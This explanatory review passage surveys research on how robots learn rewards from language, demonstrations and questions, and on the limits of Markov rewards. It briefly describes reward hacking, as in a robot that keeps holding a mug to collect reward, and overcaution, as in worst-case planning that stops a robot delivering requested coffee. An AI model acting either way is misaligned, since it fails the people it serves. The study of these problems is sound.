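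Hwang and colleagues tested this with simulated people who had preferences about five features: the mug's orientation and the distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each feature could have a positive, negative or zero weight, which gives 242 possible preferences, excluding the one where every weight is zero. They trained on 40 of these and tested on 30 others, measuring how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two trajectories.

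Masked IRL did up to 15% better than an earlier method that gave the network the instruction without a mask, and it needed up to 4.7 times less data. In a test on a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, the robot lost 44.8% less reward when it chose trajectories using masks from the language model than when it used the earlier method.

Masked IRL mostly solves the problem of having too many features. It can find the mug's tilt because the 19 numbers include the gripper's orientation, but they don't include how full the mug is. If someone says "be careful, it's full to the brim", the model has no number for fullness to mark as relevant.

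### What does "stay away" refer to?

Instructions are often vague, so Masked IRL can use a demonstration to clarify them. Given the instruction "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstrated path with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration bends around a laptop, the model can rewrite the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop". If several explanations fit, it can return more than one.

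Hwang and colleagues tried two kinds of vague instruction. Some left out the object, as in "Stay close", and others gave only the object, as in "Table". The rewritten instructions included the correct one 76.4% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 42% of the time, since the first kind leaves three possible objects and the second leaves two possible directions.

The test covered only six simple preferences, each about a single object. The researchers also generated five rounds of rewritten instructions and trained the reward models only on the most accurate round, so the reported improvement in the learned rewards is probably somewhat larger than a robot would get from a single round.

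With clear instructions, GPT-4o's masks marked every number that mattered, but about a fifth of the numbers they marked were irrelevant. With vague instructions, almost half were irrelevant, and rewriting the instructions first reduced this to about 30%.

### Adding, widening and removing features

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which can also create features that the robot doesn't have. After someone comments on the robot's behaviour, a language model edits the feature list in three steps:

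1. Add: the model decides whether the existing features cover the comment. If they don't, it proposes one new feature and writes code to measure it.
2. Generalise: the model works out the reason for the comment and widens features to match. For example, it may replace distance from the laptop with distance from electronics.
3. Mask: the model checks each feature and removes those that aren't relevant.

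If a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX might add a feature for the laptop, widen it to cover all electronics and remove an old feature about a wooden bowl. The robot then infers the features' weights from demonstrations. The order of the steps matters because a new feature may need widening, and the model should choose which features to remove based on their final versions.

The researchers compared FLEX with three other methods in a simulated grid, where a robot had to avoid things like a hot stove. They set up seven scenarios, each needing a different combination of edits. A score of 1 means that the robot took the best possible path, and 0 means the worst:

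| Edits needed | Only adds features | Only removes features from a long list | Rewrites the list in one step | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
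| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

FLEX came first or tied for first every time. However, the researchers built the scenarios around its three operations, so the results don't show how often a household robot would need each one. The comparison with the method that rewrites the list in one step is more informative, because that method could make any edit but was much less reliable.

When the researchers ran each operation separately 105 times, adding went wrong in 8.6% of trials, generalising in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about 17% of comments would lead to at least one wrong edit. Some wrong edits may do little harm, and a later comment may repair others.

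The experiments also gave the language model a lot of help. Each object came with a list of properties, such as "metal" and "electronic" for the laptop, so widening a feature mostly meant choosing the right property. In the robot-arm tests, the model's instructions included example code for measuring distance and the tilt of a coffee cup. A robot in a real kitchen would have to recognise the objects and their properties itself.

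Twelve people then compared FLEX with the method that only adds features and the one that only removes them. They used each method on one of three tasks: carrying coffee past electronics, a candle past flammable objects, or a bowling ball past fragile ones. Participants typed five comments per task, and the objects changed between comments. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both other methods at understanding what they meant, and higher than the method that only adds features at doing the task and avoiding unintended effects. They didn't find it significantly easier to use.

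The study took place in simulation because some of the rival methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers chose the preferences and showed participants the correct path next to the robot's. They later combined the participants' comments with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence. This is good evidence that FLEX can interpret ordinary comments, but none of the participants were teaching the robot their own preferences.

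### Do words give the features and demonstrations the weights?

In both Masked IRL and FLEX, people use words to convey what matters and demonstrations to show how to act on it. In FLEX, demonstrations alone determine how much each feature counts. This is often sensible because, as noted in the opening section, people find it easier to list what matters than to say how much each thing matters.

But words can also convey how much a feature matters. If someone says "Stay even further away from the laptop", they are naming a feature and asking for more weight on it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that FLEX ignores the request for more weight. If distance from the laptop is already on the list of features and the edits leave the list unchanged, the robot will take the same path again until a new demonstration changes the weight, whereas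 a push on the arm would have changed it immediately.

Demonstrations can also reveal which features matter. Masked IRL uses the shape of a demonstrated path to work out what "Stay away" refers to. Its instructions also convey something about the weights, since "stay close" and "stay away" involve the same features but require opposite weights. A robot should therefore be able to learn about both features and weights from either source, even if words are usually better for features and demonstrations for weights.

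The researchers also report that the language model's common sense, which FLEX relies on, fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Suppose someone says "Keep it away from the laptop" because their partner is working there and hates interruptions. FLEX will probably infer that the person is worried about spills and widen the feature to all electronics. The robot will then detour around phones unnecessarily, and it will carry coffee right past the partner when they are reading a book.

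The robot could check for the first of these errors by testing whether the wider feature explains the person's demonstrations better than the original one. Suppose the person keeps away from the laptop in 18 out of 20 deliveries and passes close to the phone half the time, regardless of whether they avoid the laptop. The best fit is β = 2.2 with a feature for the laptop alone and β = 1.7 with one that averages over both devices, as FLEX's distance features do. That drop is too small to indicate an error by itself, but the 20 deliveries are about 59 times as likely under the narrower feature as under the wider one. To make this comparison, FLEX would have to keep the original feature, which it currently replaces. It would also need 20 deliveries, so asking "Does that go for your phone too?" would be quicker.

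## What should a robot do about what was left unsaid?

Suppose someone asks for coffee without mentioning the laptop. If the robot gives closeness to the laptop a weight of zero, it assumes the person doesn't care how close the mug gets. It would then carry the mug over the keyboard whenever that shortened the path, and a better planner would only find more such shortcuts.

### When an omission does the most damage

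Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when an incomplete reward leads to a bad outcome. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, such as fast delivery and a safe laptop, but the reward they give the robot mentions only some of them. They prove that the person can end up arbitrarily badly off under these conditions:

- The person always wants more of every attribute.
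- The attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot eventually can't raise one without lowering another.
- The reward never changes, and the robot keeps increasing it as far as possible.
- The omitted attributes can fall far enough.
- Gains in some attributes can't make up for losses in others forever. (Formally, the achievable states that give the person at least any chosen level of utility form a closed and bounded set.)

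As an invented example, suppose that gaining x points from faster delivery costs the person x² points in the safety of their laptop:

| Gain from speed | Loss of safety | Total for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | −6 |

A robot told only about speed helps at first, then does harm. It stops only when safety can't fall any further, so the final loss depends on how low safety can go. If each point of speed gained always reduced safety by one point, the robot could continue forever without making the person worse off. The last condition rules out this constant trade-off.

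Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. The highest possible total score is 20, with 5 for each. If the system maximises only the sum of the first two scores, and no score can go below zero, it ends with about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for the others, a total of 14.1.

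The theorem is less alarming for a single delivery, which can do only limited damage, such as ruining a laptop. The person's wishes also don't always compete. In the four-path example, path B keeps the mug away from both the laptop and the person. The theorem's conditions fit better when a robot runs a household for years on the same instructions.

A reward can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate step can make a robot stay at that step. For example, if a robot earns a small reward for holding a full mug and has a long wait between orders, it might earn more by never handing the mug over.

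Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by updating the reward as the robot works. Other researchers have designed robots that treat the objective as uncertain from the start.

### What the designer had in mind

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot called Rob to reach a pot of gold quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Rob then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. If Rob takes her reward literally, it may drive into the lava.

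But Alice only had places without lava in mind. A reward with a penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so her silence about lava reveals nothing about whether she minds it. Rob can express this as

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w),

where w̃ is the weights Alice wrote and w is a candidate for the weights she really has. φ̃ is the average features that Rob would produce by following w̃ in the environment she designed for, and β is how good she is at designing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written.

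In the coffee example, suppose the designer writes a reward that mentions only path length, and the robot starts out giving equal probability to two true weights on closeness to the laptop, 0 and −2. For simplicity, suppose also that the designer could only have written this reward or one that includes the −2. If the designer tested the reward at a table without a laptop, both rewards would have produced the same path, so the probability the robot gives −2 stays at 50%. If a laptop was in the way, with the direct path and detour from the opening section, that probability falls to 31% with β = 1 and to less than 1% with β = 5. Leaving a feature out of the reward is therefore evidence that the designer doesn't care about it only if including it would have changed the robot's behavior in testing.

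Computing Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. As a shortcut, the robot can plan with the written reward in the original environment, treat the resulting behavior as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and run inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where it did substantially better than following the reward literally. In one example, two sensors that had always agreed during training gave conflicting readings for some cells, with one indicating grass and the other the target. A robot that followed the reward literally went to those cells, while a robot using the method went to a target that both sensors detected. The method also let the robot use raw sensor readings to avoid lava when the designer hadn't built a lava detector.

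The robot has to know which environments the designer had in mind. Someone who asks for coffee hasn't tested the request in any environment, so the robot would have to guess what they were picturing.

### Caution can become paralysis

Uncertainty about lava isn't enough to make a robot avoid it. If Rob thinks Alice is as likely to like lava as to dislike it, the average weight is zero, and planning for the average will still take Rob through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine their method with risk-averse planning. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several versions. The robot can choose the plan with the best worst case, calculated for each state or for the whole trajectory, or it can compare each state with a baseline.

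Too much caution can stop the robot from doing anything. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 3 points, and every route passes one object that nobody has mentioned, such as a phone. There is a 2% chance that the object is off limits, in which case the robot loses 10 points for passing it. Delivering the coffee is then worth 2.8 points on average but −7 in the worst case. Standing still is worth 0, so a robot that plans for the worst case never delivers the coffee. The worst case can only get worse as the robot considers more possible objections.

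Taking the worst case for each state is even more cautious than taking it for the whole trajectory. Suppose a route passes a phone and some papers, and the robot knows that at most one of them is off limits. The worst case for the whole trajectory is −7. Taking the worst case separately at each object gives −17, which is impossible under any single hypothesis.

A compromise is to average over only the worst outcomes. In the phone example, the worst 10% average 1 point, so the robot delivers the coffee, but the worst 5% average −1, so with that cutoff it doesn't. Someone has to choose the percentage, and the choice reflects how much risk they are willing to accept on the person's behalf.

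The baseline is also a choice. The robot usually can't tell from people's behaviour whether a constant has been added to every trajectory's reward, so it needs a common reference point before it can compare worst cases across reward functions. Standing still, the obvious candidate, isn't neutral if the person needs the drink to take a pill or if the robot stops with the mug above the keyboard.

The robot could also ask about the phone. If the person answers honestly, asking raises the average from 2.8 to 2.94 points before any penalty for asking, so it is worthwhile only if that penalty is less than 0.14 points. With a 20% chance that the phone is off limits, asking raises the average from 1 to 2.4 points before the penalty.

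### A reward that only the person knows

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a framework in which a robot can make this kind of calculation for all its decisions. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now often call such problems assistance games. The person and the robot share the reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Both try to maximise the total reward.

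The robot asks, waits, watches or acts, whichever it expects to lead to the highest reward, so nobody has to program a separate rule for asking questions. The person also has a reason to teach, since the robot's later actions affect the reward they share.

Solving these games is hard because the robot has to plan for many possible objectives and for how the person might respond to each action. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues introduced AssistanceZero, which trains a neural network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, then uses those predictions to plan. They tested it in Minecraft, where an assistant helped someone build a structure without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the person wanted. AssistanceZero did better than imitation learning and ordinary reinforcement learning, and in a study with real people it reduced the number of actions they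 needed.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work with far more goals than anyone could list. But every goal was a structure made of blocks, so the assistant knew what kind of thing the person wanted. If θ has no component for the laptop, even a perfect solution to the game won't protect the laptop. The robot still needs an accurate model of how people behave.

### Finding what the teaching missed

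Suppose the laptop is on the robot's list of features, but the person was concentrating on keeping the mug upright and let its distance from the laptop vary. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, present a method called ASQ for finding such underspecified features. It gives each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(ξ) ).

If βᵢ is close to zero, the demonstrations contain almost no information about wᵢ. The robot also can't tell whether the person didn't attend to the feature (βᵢ near zero) or doesn't care about it (wᵢ near zero).

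ASQ looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, then asks about them:

1. It calculates how much each feature varies.
2. It compares this with simulated demonstrators who did or didn't pay attention to the feature.
3. It finds the most likely set of neglected features, using a language model to exclude those that wouldn't matter to most people.
4. It names them, for example by telling the person that it is unsure how to handle distance to the laptop, and requests more demonstrations.
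5. It learns the weights from all the demonstrations, relying mainly on the new ones for the features it named and on the old ones for the rest.

The comparison in the second step matters because some features naturally vary more than others. Suppose the distance from the laptop has a standard deviation of 6 cm for attentive demonstrators and 12 cm for inattentive ones. A standard deviation of 12 cm across ten demonstrations is then about 1,400 times as likely from an inattentive person as from an attentive one, while a standard deviation of 8 cm is almost equally likely from either.

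In simulations, a robot arm carrying coffee started with ten demonstrations that neglected one feature and received up to five more. With ASQ, it learned better rewards than a robot that requested demonstrations about randomly chosen features. The advantage remained when the demonstrations neglected two features or the scene contained irrelevant objects, though its size varied.

Twelve people then guided a real robot arm. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. For each task, the robot started with demonstrations that neglected either the laptop or the person, and participants added three more. Before they did, the robot either gave no guidance, showed them the motion it had learned, or named the neglected feature.

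Naming the neglected feature raised the reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its motion. These differences were significant, but they depended on how the robot weighted the new demonstrations. When it weighted all the demonstrations equally, the reward fell by 0.017 even after the feature was named. When it assumed in all three conditions that people had attended to the neglected feature, the differences were no longer significant.

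So the explanation helped mainly by justifying the robot's assumption about what people were attending to. It also changed what people did, since they mostly reported concentrating on the feature the robot named, whereas those who watched its motion often misidentified the problem. But naming the feature didn't significantly reduce their workload. Five people preferred having the feature named, five preferred seeing the robot's motion, and two preferred no guidance.

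### Turning the diagnosis into better questions

If someone struggled to demonstrate a feature the first time, asking them to try again may not help much. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have the robot ask for comparisons instead. They use the earlier diagnosis to set the robot's prior belief about the weights:

P(w) ∝ exp( −½ (w − μ)ᵀ Λ (w − μ) ),

where μ is the best guess for each weight and Λ is how sure the robot is of those guesses.

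| Kind of feature | Best guess | How sure the robot is |
|---|---|---|
| Taught well | The estimate from the demonstrations | As sure as the demonstrations justify |
| Underspecified | 0 | Not at all, so the prior is flat |
| Probably irrelevant | 0 | More sure the less relevant a language model considers the feature |

The flat part of the new prior discards misleading evidence from the demonstrations, which a standard method would use its first few questions to correct. With this prior, the questions with the highest expected information gain are about the underspecified features. The robot also tells the person which feature to focus on when answering.

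In simulation, the new prior improved the learned behaviour over standard comparison-based learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene where the robot was carrying a utensil and the demonstrations had neglected both the utensil's distance from the person and whether it pointed at them.

Telling the simulated person what to focus on helped at first but could do harm later. Answers about only the laptop can't show how much the laptop matters relative to keeping the mug upright. The method also limits the length of the weight vector to 1, so if the answers push the laptop's weight to 0.9, the weight on keeping the mug upright can't be more than about 0.44, even if the demonstrations suggested 0.8.

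Another 12 people tested the method by answering ten questions per task about simulated deliveries. Both the new prior and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more useful. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload, but people didn't feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

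Merker and colleagues also compared these participants with those in the earlier study who had given demonstrations after an explanation. Physical demand was 3.8 out of 100 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations, but the difference in overall workload wasn't significant.

In both user studies, the researchers told the robot which features the teaching had neglected. The studies therefore test whether the robot's requests help once it has the right features. The simulations also test how well the robot identifies those features itself. They show that if it wrongly decides that the demonstrations neglected a feature, it discards good evidence and starts from a worse position.

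### When variation means indifference

Until the robot asks, ASQ can't tell whether a person doesn't care about a feature or just isn't paying attention to it. If the person keeps varying the feature after the robot draws attention to it, they probably don't care about it.

Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to be indifferent to the laptop or to care about it but not have been paying attention to it. The robot asks about the laptop and gets three more demonstrations. As in the earlier examples, someone who cares avoids the laptop 88% of the time, and someone who is indifferent avoids it half the time. If all three demonstrations avoid the laptop, the robot's estimate of the probability that the person cares rises to 85%. If only one does, the estimate falls to 9%.

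But the robot's question may affect the answer. If a robot says it is unsure about the laptop, a helpful person may assume that they are supposed to avoid it. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters at all. Their studies can't show how well the robot would recognise that a person doesn't care about a feature, because participants were told that all four features mattered.

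The language model doesn't solve this problem, since it predicts what matters to a typical person. It would probably keep the laptop on the list for someone who doesn't care about it, so the robot would waste a question on it. Leaving out a feature that matters is worse, because if a person wants the mug kept away from an apple for some private reason, the robot may start with a strong belief that the apple is irrelevant and never ask.

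Wide variation can also come from a preference that a simple weight doesn't capture. Suppose someone wants the mug at least 20 cm from the laptop and doesn't care how much farther away it is. Their deliveries might pass at any distance from 20 to 80 cm, a wide variation even though they were careful every time. A feature may also vary little only because the table left no room for more. Unless the simulated demonstrators face the same limits, the robot could mistake this low variation for careful teaching.

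### Working out a goal from conversation

ASQ asks about features already on the robot's list, but in a conversation people can mention anything. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes GOOD, a system first presented in 2024 that keeps a list of possible goals in plain language, with a probability for each.

To update these probabilities, GOOD asks a language model to play a person with each goal and measures how likely that person would be to say what the user just said. Suppose the user says "Not near my screen, please", and someone who wants to protect their laptop is 20 times as likely to say this as someone who only wants coffee quickly, and four times as likely as someone with no specified goal. If the three possibilities were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities become 77%, 4% and 19%, respectively.

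If a person with no specified goal becomes the most likely explanation, the goals on the list probably don't fit, and GOOD prompts a language model to propose new ones. A low β can similarly indicate that a robot is missing a feature, but GOOD can also try to fill the gap immediately.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on ten shopping tasks and five simulated household tasks, with a language model playing the user. Human raters thought it did better than a version that kept a list of goals without calculating probabilities, but not significantly better than a version that had no list and acted on the conversation so far. The probabilities may still be useful for deciding when to ask another question, but the researchers didn't test this separately.

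### Do current models ask?

Several tests from 2026 examine whether AI models can work out what people leave unsaid. In *IntentionNav* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026), simulated robots must find the right object from an indirect request, such as "the room feels stuffy". Three vision-language models identified the kind of object in 48.3% of attempts. They stopped within two metres of it in 24.9%, and within one metre with the object in view in only 5.5%. The robots came within two metres at some point in 68.7% of attempts, so many of them failed because they didn't recognise the object or didn't know when to stop.

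In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave language models planning problems with some of the person's goals removed. They also gave the models the plan the person expected the robot to follow. None of the models asked questions unprompted, but the prompts requested an immediate answer, which probably discouraged asking.

When Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions first, the results were mixed. On block-stacking problems, Google's Gemma model identified the exact set of goals 42% of the time, up from 13%. On problems about exploration rovers, Alibaba's Qwen model fell from 52% to 37%. Asking also raised the share of Qwen's answers that included goals the person didn't have, from 11% to 36%. Another language model played the person and often listed the missing goals outright, so even the improvements are weak evidence that the models are good at asking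 questions.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates what an agent should infer from what it should ask. Its agents operate a simulated iPhone for an invented user with 3,051 recorded activities. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in the history, but it has to ask about the time and the number of people.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven models tested. It completed 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but got every detail right in only 47.7% of the 130 tasks. It asked the user for only about 44% of the details it could not learn any other way.

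Ning and colleagues then had two models look for missing information and ask about it before starting each task:

| Agent | Needed details it asked about | Requests that were necessary | Tasks completely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.7% | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, asking first | 85.0% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21.2% | 70.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, asking first | 69.0% | 60.9% | 35.4% |

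When the agents asked first, they completed more tasks correctly but also asked more unnecessary questions. Giving them more of the user's history reduced the unnecessary questions, but it didn't make them better at noticing what information the history lacked.

Sometimes the models detected a missing detail but guessed anyway, and in other cases they didn't detect that there was a decision to make. One agent booked a round trip for whatever dates the app had filled in. A robot that takes the shortest path over a laptop makes the same kind of mistake, because its planner has filled in a route that the person never chose.

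The agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable, perhaps because the missing option signaled a problem. An open laptop doesn't block a mug's path, so a robot would get no such signal.

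## Can one reward function hold many aims?

Suppose the robot arm can carry the coffee along three paths, each with a score from 0 to 1 for speed and for the laptop's safety:

| Path | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 1 | 0 |
| Beside the laptop | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wide detour | 0 | 1 |

Some people would choose the path beside the laptop because it is tolerably fast and tolerably safe. A robot whose reward is a weighted sum of speed and safety will never choose it unless both weights are negative. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, the larger one is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme paths scores at least 0.5, while the compromise scores 0.4. Negative weights could make the compromise win, but the robot would then prefer a slow, dangerous path to a fast, safe one.

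More demonstrations don't solve the problem. If a person takes the compromise in eight deliveries out of ten and each of the other paths once, the best-fitting non-negative weights are both zero. The robot therefore infers no preference at all, even though the person chose fairly consistently. Researchers still use weighted sums, for example in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*.

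### Adding a feature for balance

A designer can fix this by adding a third feature, the smaller of the two scores, which is 0.4 for the compromise and 0 for the other paths. With a weight of 1 on all three features, the compromise scores 1.2 and the others score 1. Adding the feature and choosing the best weights again also makes the ten deliveries about 99 times as likely.

The repair took only ten deliveries because the designer already suspected the right feature. Ten features form 45 pairs, and the smaller value in any pair might matter. The robot could also consider products, thresholds and groups of three. With few demonstrations, some of these candidates will fit by coincidence.

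The ten deliveries also can't show which repair is right. The product of speed and safety explains them as well as the smaller score does, since it is 0.16 for the compromise and 0 for the others. To tell the two repairs apart, the robot could ask for a choice between a path that scores 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for safety and one that scores 0.5 for both. The balanced path is better by the smaller score (0.5 against 0.3), but the faster path is slightly better by the product (0.27 against 0.25).

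Combining aims can also require more memory. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward is Markov, meaning that at each step it depends only on the current state and action. This works if the robot's objective is the sum of its speed and safety scores, because each step can add to that sum. If the objective is the smaller of the two totals, the robot has to keep both running totals as part of its state so that it can be rewarded with the smaller one at the end. If it records each total at ten levels, two totals multiply the number of states by 100, and ten totals multiply it by ten billion.

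### What a Markov reward can't express

Suppose a person drinks coffee every morning and afternoon, and wants the robot to use the red mug for one and the blue mug for the other, in either order. Let r₁ and b₁ be the rewards for using the red or blue mug in the morning, and r₂ and b₂ the rewards in the afternoon. The two plans the person wants are worth r₁ + b₂ and b₁ + r₂. The two unwanted plans, which use the same mug twice, are worth r₁ + r₂ and b₁ + b₂. The wanted plans add up to the same total as the unwanted ones, so no choice of the four rewards can make both wanted plans score higher than both unwanted ones.

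This is a version of an example from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. For each, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. Another example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

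The mug problem disappears if the state records which mug the robot used in the morning. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, though it needs a complete model of the environment. They tried it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting there were some sets that no reward could express. In one test, such sets became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

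*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that any fixed policy is optimal under some reward. But robots rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. The paper proves that a single Markov reward that meets this requirement can combine several rewards only as a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, it can't put the laptop's safety first and use speed only to break ties.

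A single reward function also cannot express the aim of maximising whichever reward has the lowest average. This rule differs from the balance feature above because it averages over many deliveries before taking the minimum. A robot that flips a coin between the path over the laptop and the detour averages 0.5 on both speed and safety, so by this rule it does better than one that always takes the compromise. A person who wants every delivery to be reasonably safe would prefer the compromise. The designer has to decide whether the aims should balance within each delivery or only on average.

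A limit on risk causes a similar problem. Suppose a fast delivery is worth 3 points and has a 10% chance of a spill, while a slow one is worth 1 point and never spills. If the person accepts spills in at most 5% of deliveries, the best policy is to deliver fast half the time, for an average of 2 points. If the designer replaces the limit with a penalty for each spill, any penalty below 20 points makes the robot always deliver fast, and any penalty above 20 makes it always deliver slowly. At exactly 20, every mixture of the two has the same average score, so the robot has no reason to choose the even split.

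Skalse and Abate also consider attitudes to risk. Many people would rather have 5 points for certain than a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent this caution with a curve that gives less value to each extra point. Suppose we apply such a curve to one reward's total for every possible trajectory. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount rates of at least 0.5, no Markov reward produces the resulting totals. A Markov reward that keeps the trajectories in the same order can change the totals only by rescaling them and adding a constant.

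Their last class of tasks concerns what the robot could do, such as always being able to return to its starting state. Similarly, a person might want the arm to always be within reach of a safe place to put the mug down. For any one table, a designer could write an ordinary reward by listing the positions from which the arm can reach such a place. But no ordinary reward captures the instruction at every table, so the designer would have to make a new list whenever someone moved a lamp.

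Robots can still pursue many of these aims, because researchers have developed special algorithms for several of them. The results are more of a problem for reward learning, because a robot that fits a single Markov reward to a person's choices cannot correctly represent an objective that has one of these forms, however much data it collects.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. This is the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when it holds. They describe a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. A Markov reward can represent that ranking exactly when it satisfies five axioms. The examples here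 are invented:

| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person can rank any two outcomes or call them equally good | "I can't compare a risk to my laptop with a risk to a guest's hand" |
| Transitivity | The ranking has no cycles | Preferring the direct path to the compromise, the compromise to the detour, and the detour to the direct path |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third outcome doesn't change their order | "Spills in at most 5% of deliveries" |
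| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | "No chance of scalding someone, however small, is worth faster coffee" |
| Temporal indifference | Adding the same first step to two futures only scales the difference between them, by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends on that step | "Use whichever mug you didn't use this morning" |

The 5% limit on spills breaks independence because the person prefers the slow delivery to the fast one, but prefers the fast one if each has a 50% chance of being cancelled. The chance of cancellation halves the fast delivery's risk of a spill to 5%, which is within the limit, and the fast delivery is worth more on average.

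The first four axioms are the classic ones that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for rational choice. They guarantee a utility for each complete history, but the reward for a step might then depend on everything that came before it. Adding the fifth axiom gives

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where u is the utility, t is the first step, h is the rest of the history, and r is the Markov reward. The discount γ can vary from step to step.

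This helps show which aims a robot can handle just by remembering more. The mug preference, the balance feature and a steady dislike of risk all give each complete history a definite utility, so a robot with a suitable record of the past can represent them with a Markov reward. Memory doesn't help with the 5% limit, because that preference isn't about any single history.

Bowling and colleagues add that people's irrational behaviour doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about people's goals, not how well they pursue them. But a robot that infers goals from behaviour has to work out both what people want and how well they pursue it.

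In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number can't account for some aspects of natural and artificial intelligence, and that relying on one risks unsafe or unethical behaviour. The expressivity results don't settle this dispute. An agent could become very capable by maximising a number that leaves out much of what people want, so for a household robot, the argument about safety is more relevant than the one about intelligence.

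A robot can represent more tasks with several rewards than with one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of rewards that characterises it. In the mug example, one reward could count uses of the red mug and another uses of the blue mug, and a plan would be acceptable if both totals were at least 1. Bowling and colleagues note that representing these extra tasks always violates at least one of the axioms. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that Markov rewards and temporal logic, which the next section covers, can each express some orderings of policies that the other can't.

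### When the answers come from different people

Even if each person's objective fits a Markov reward, their combined answers may not fit one. Suppose several people share the robot and answer its questions about the three paths. In 60% of answers, the path over the laptop ranks first, the path beside it second and the detour last. In the other 40%, the path beside the laptop ranks first, the detour second and the path over it last. The robot doesn't record who gave each answer.

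| Path | Wins against "over" | Wins against "beside" | Wins against "detour" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Beside the laptop | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Wide detour | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

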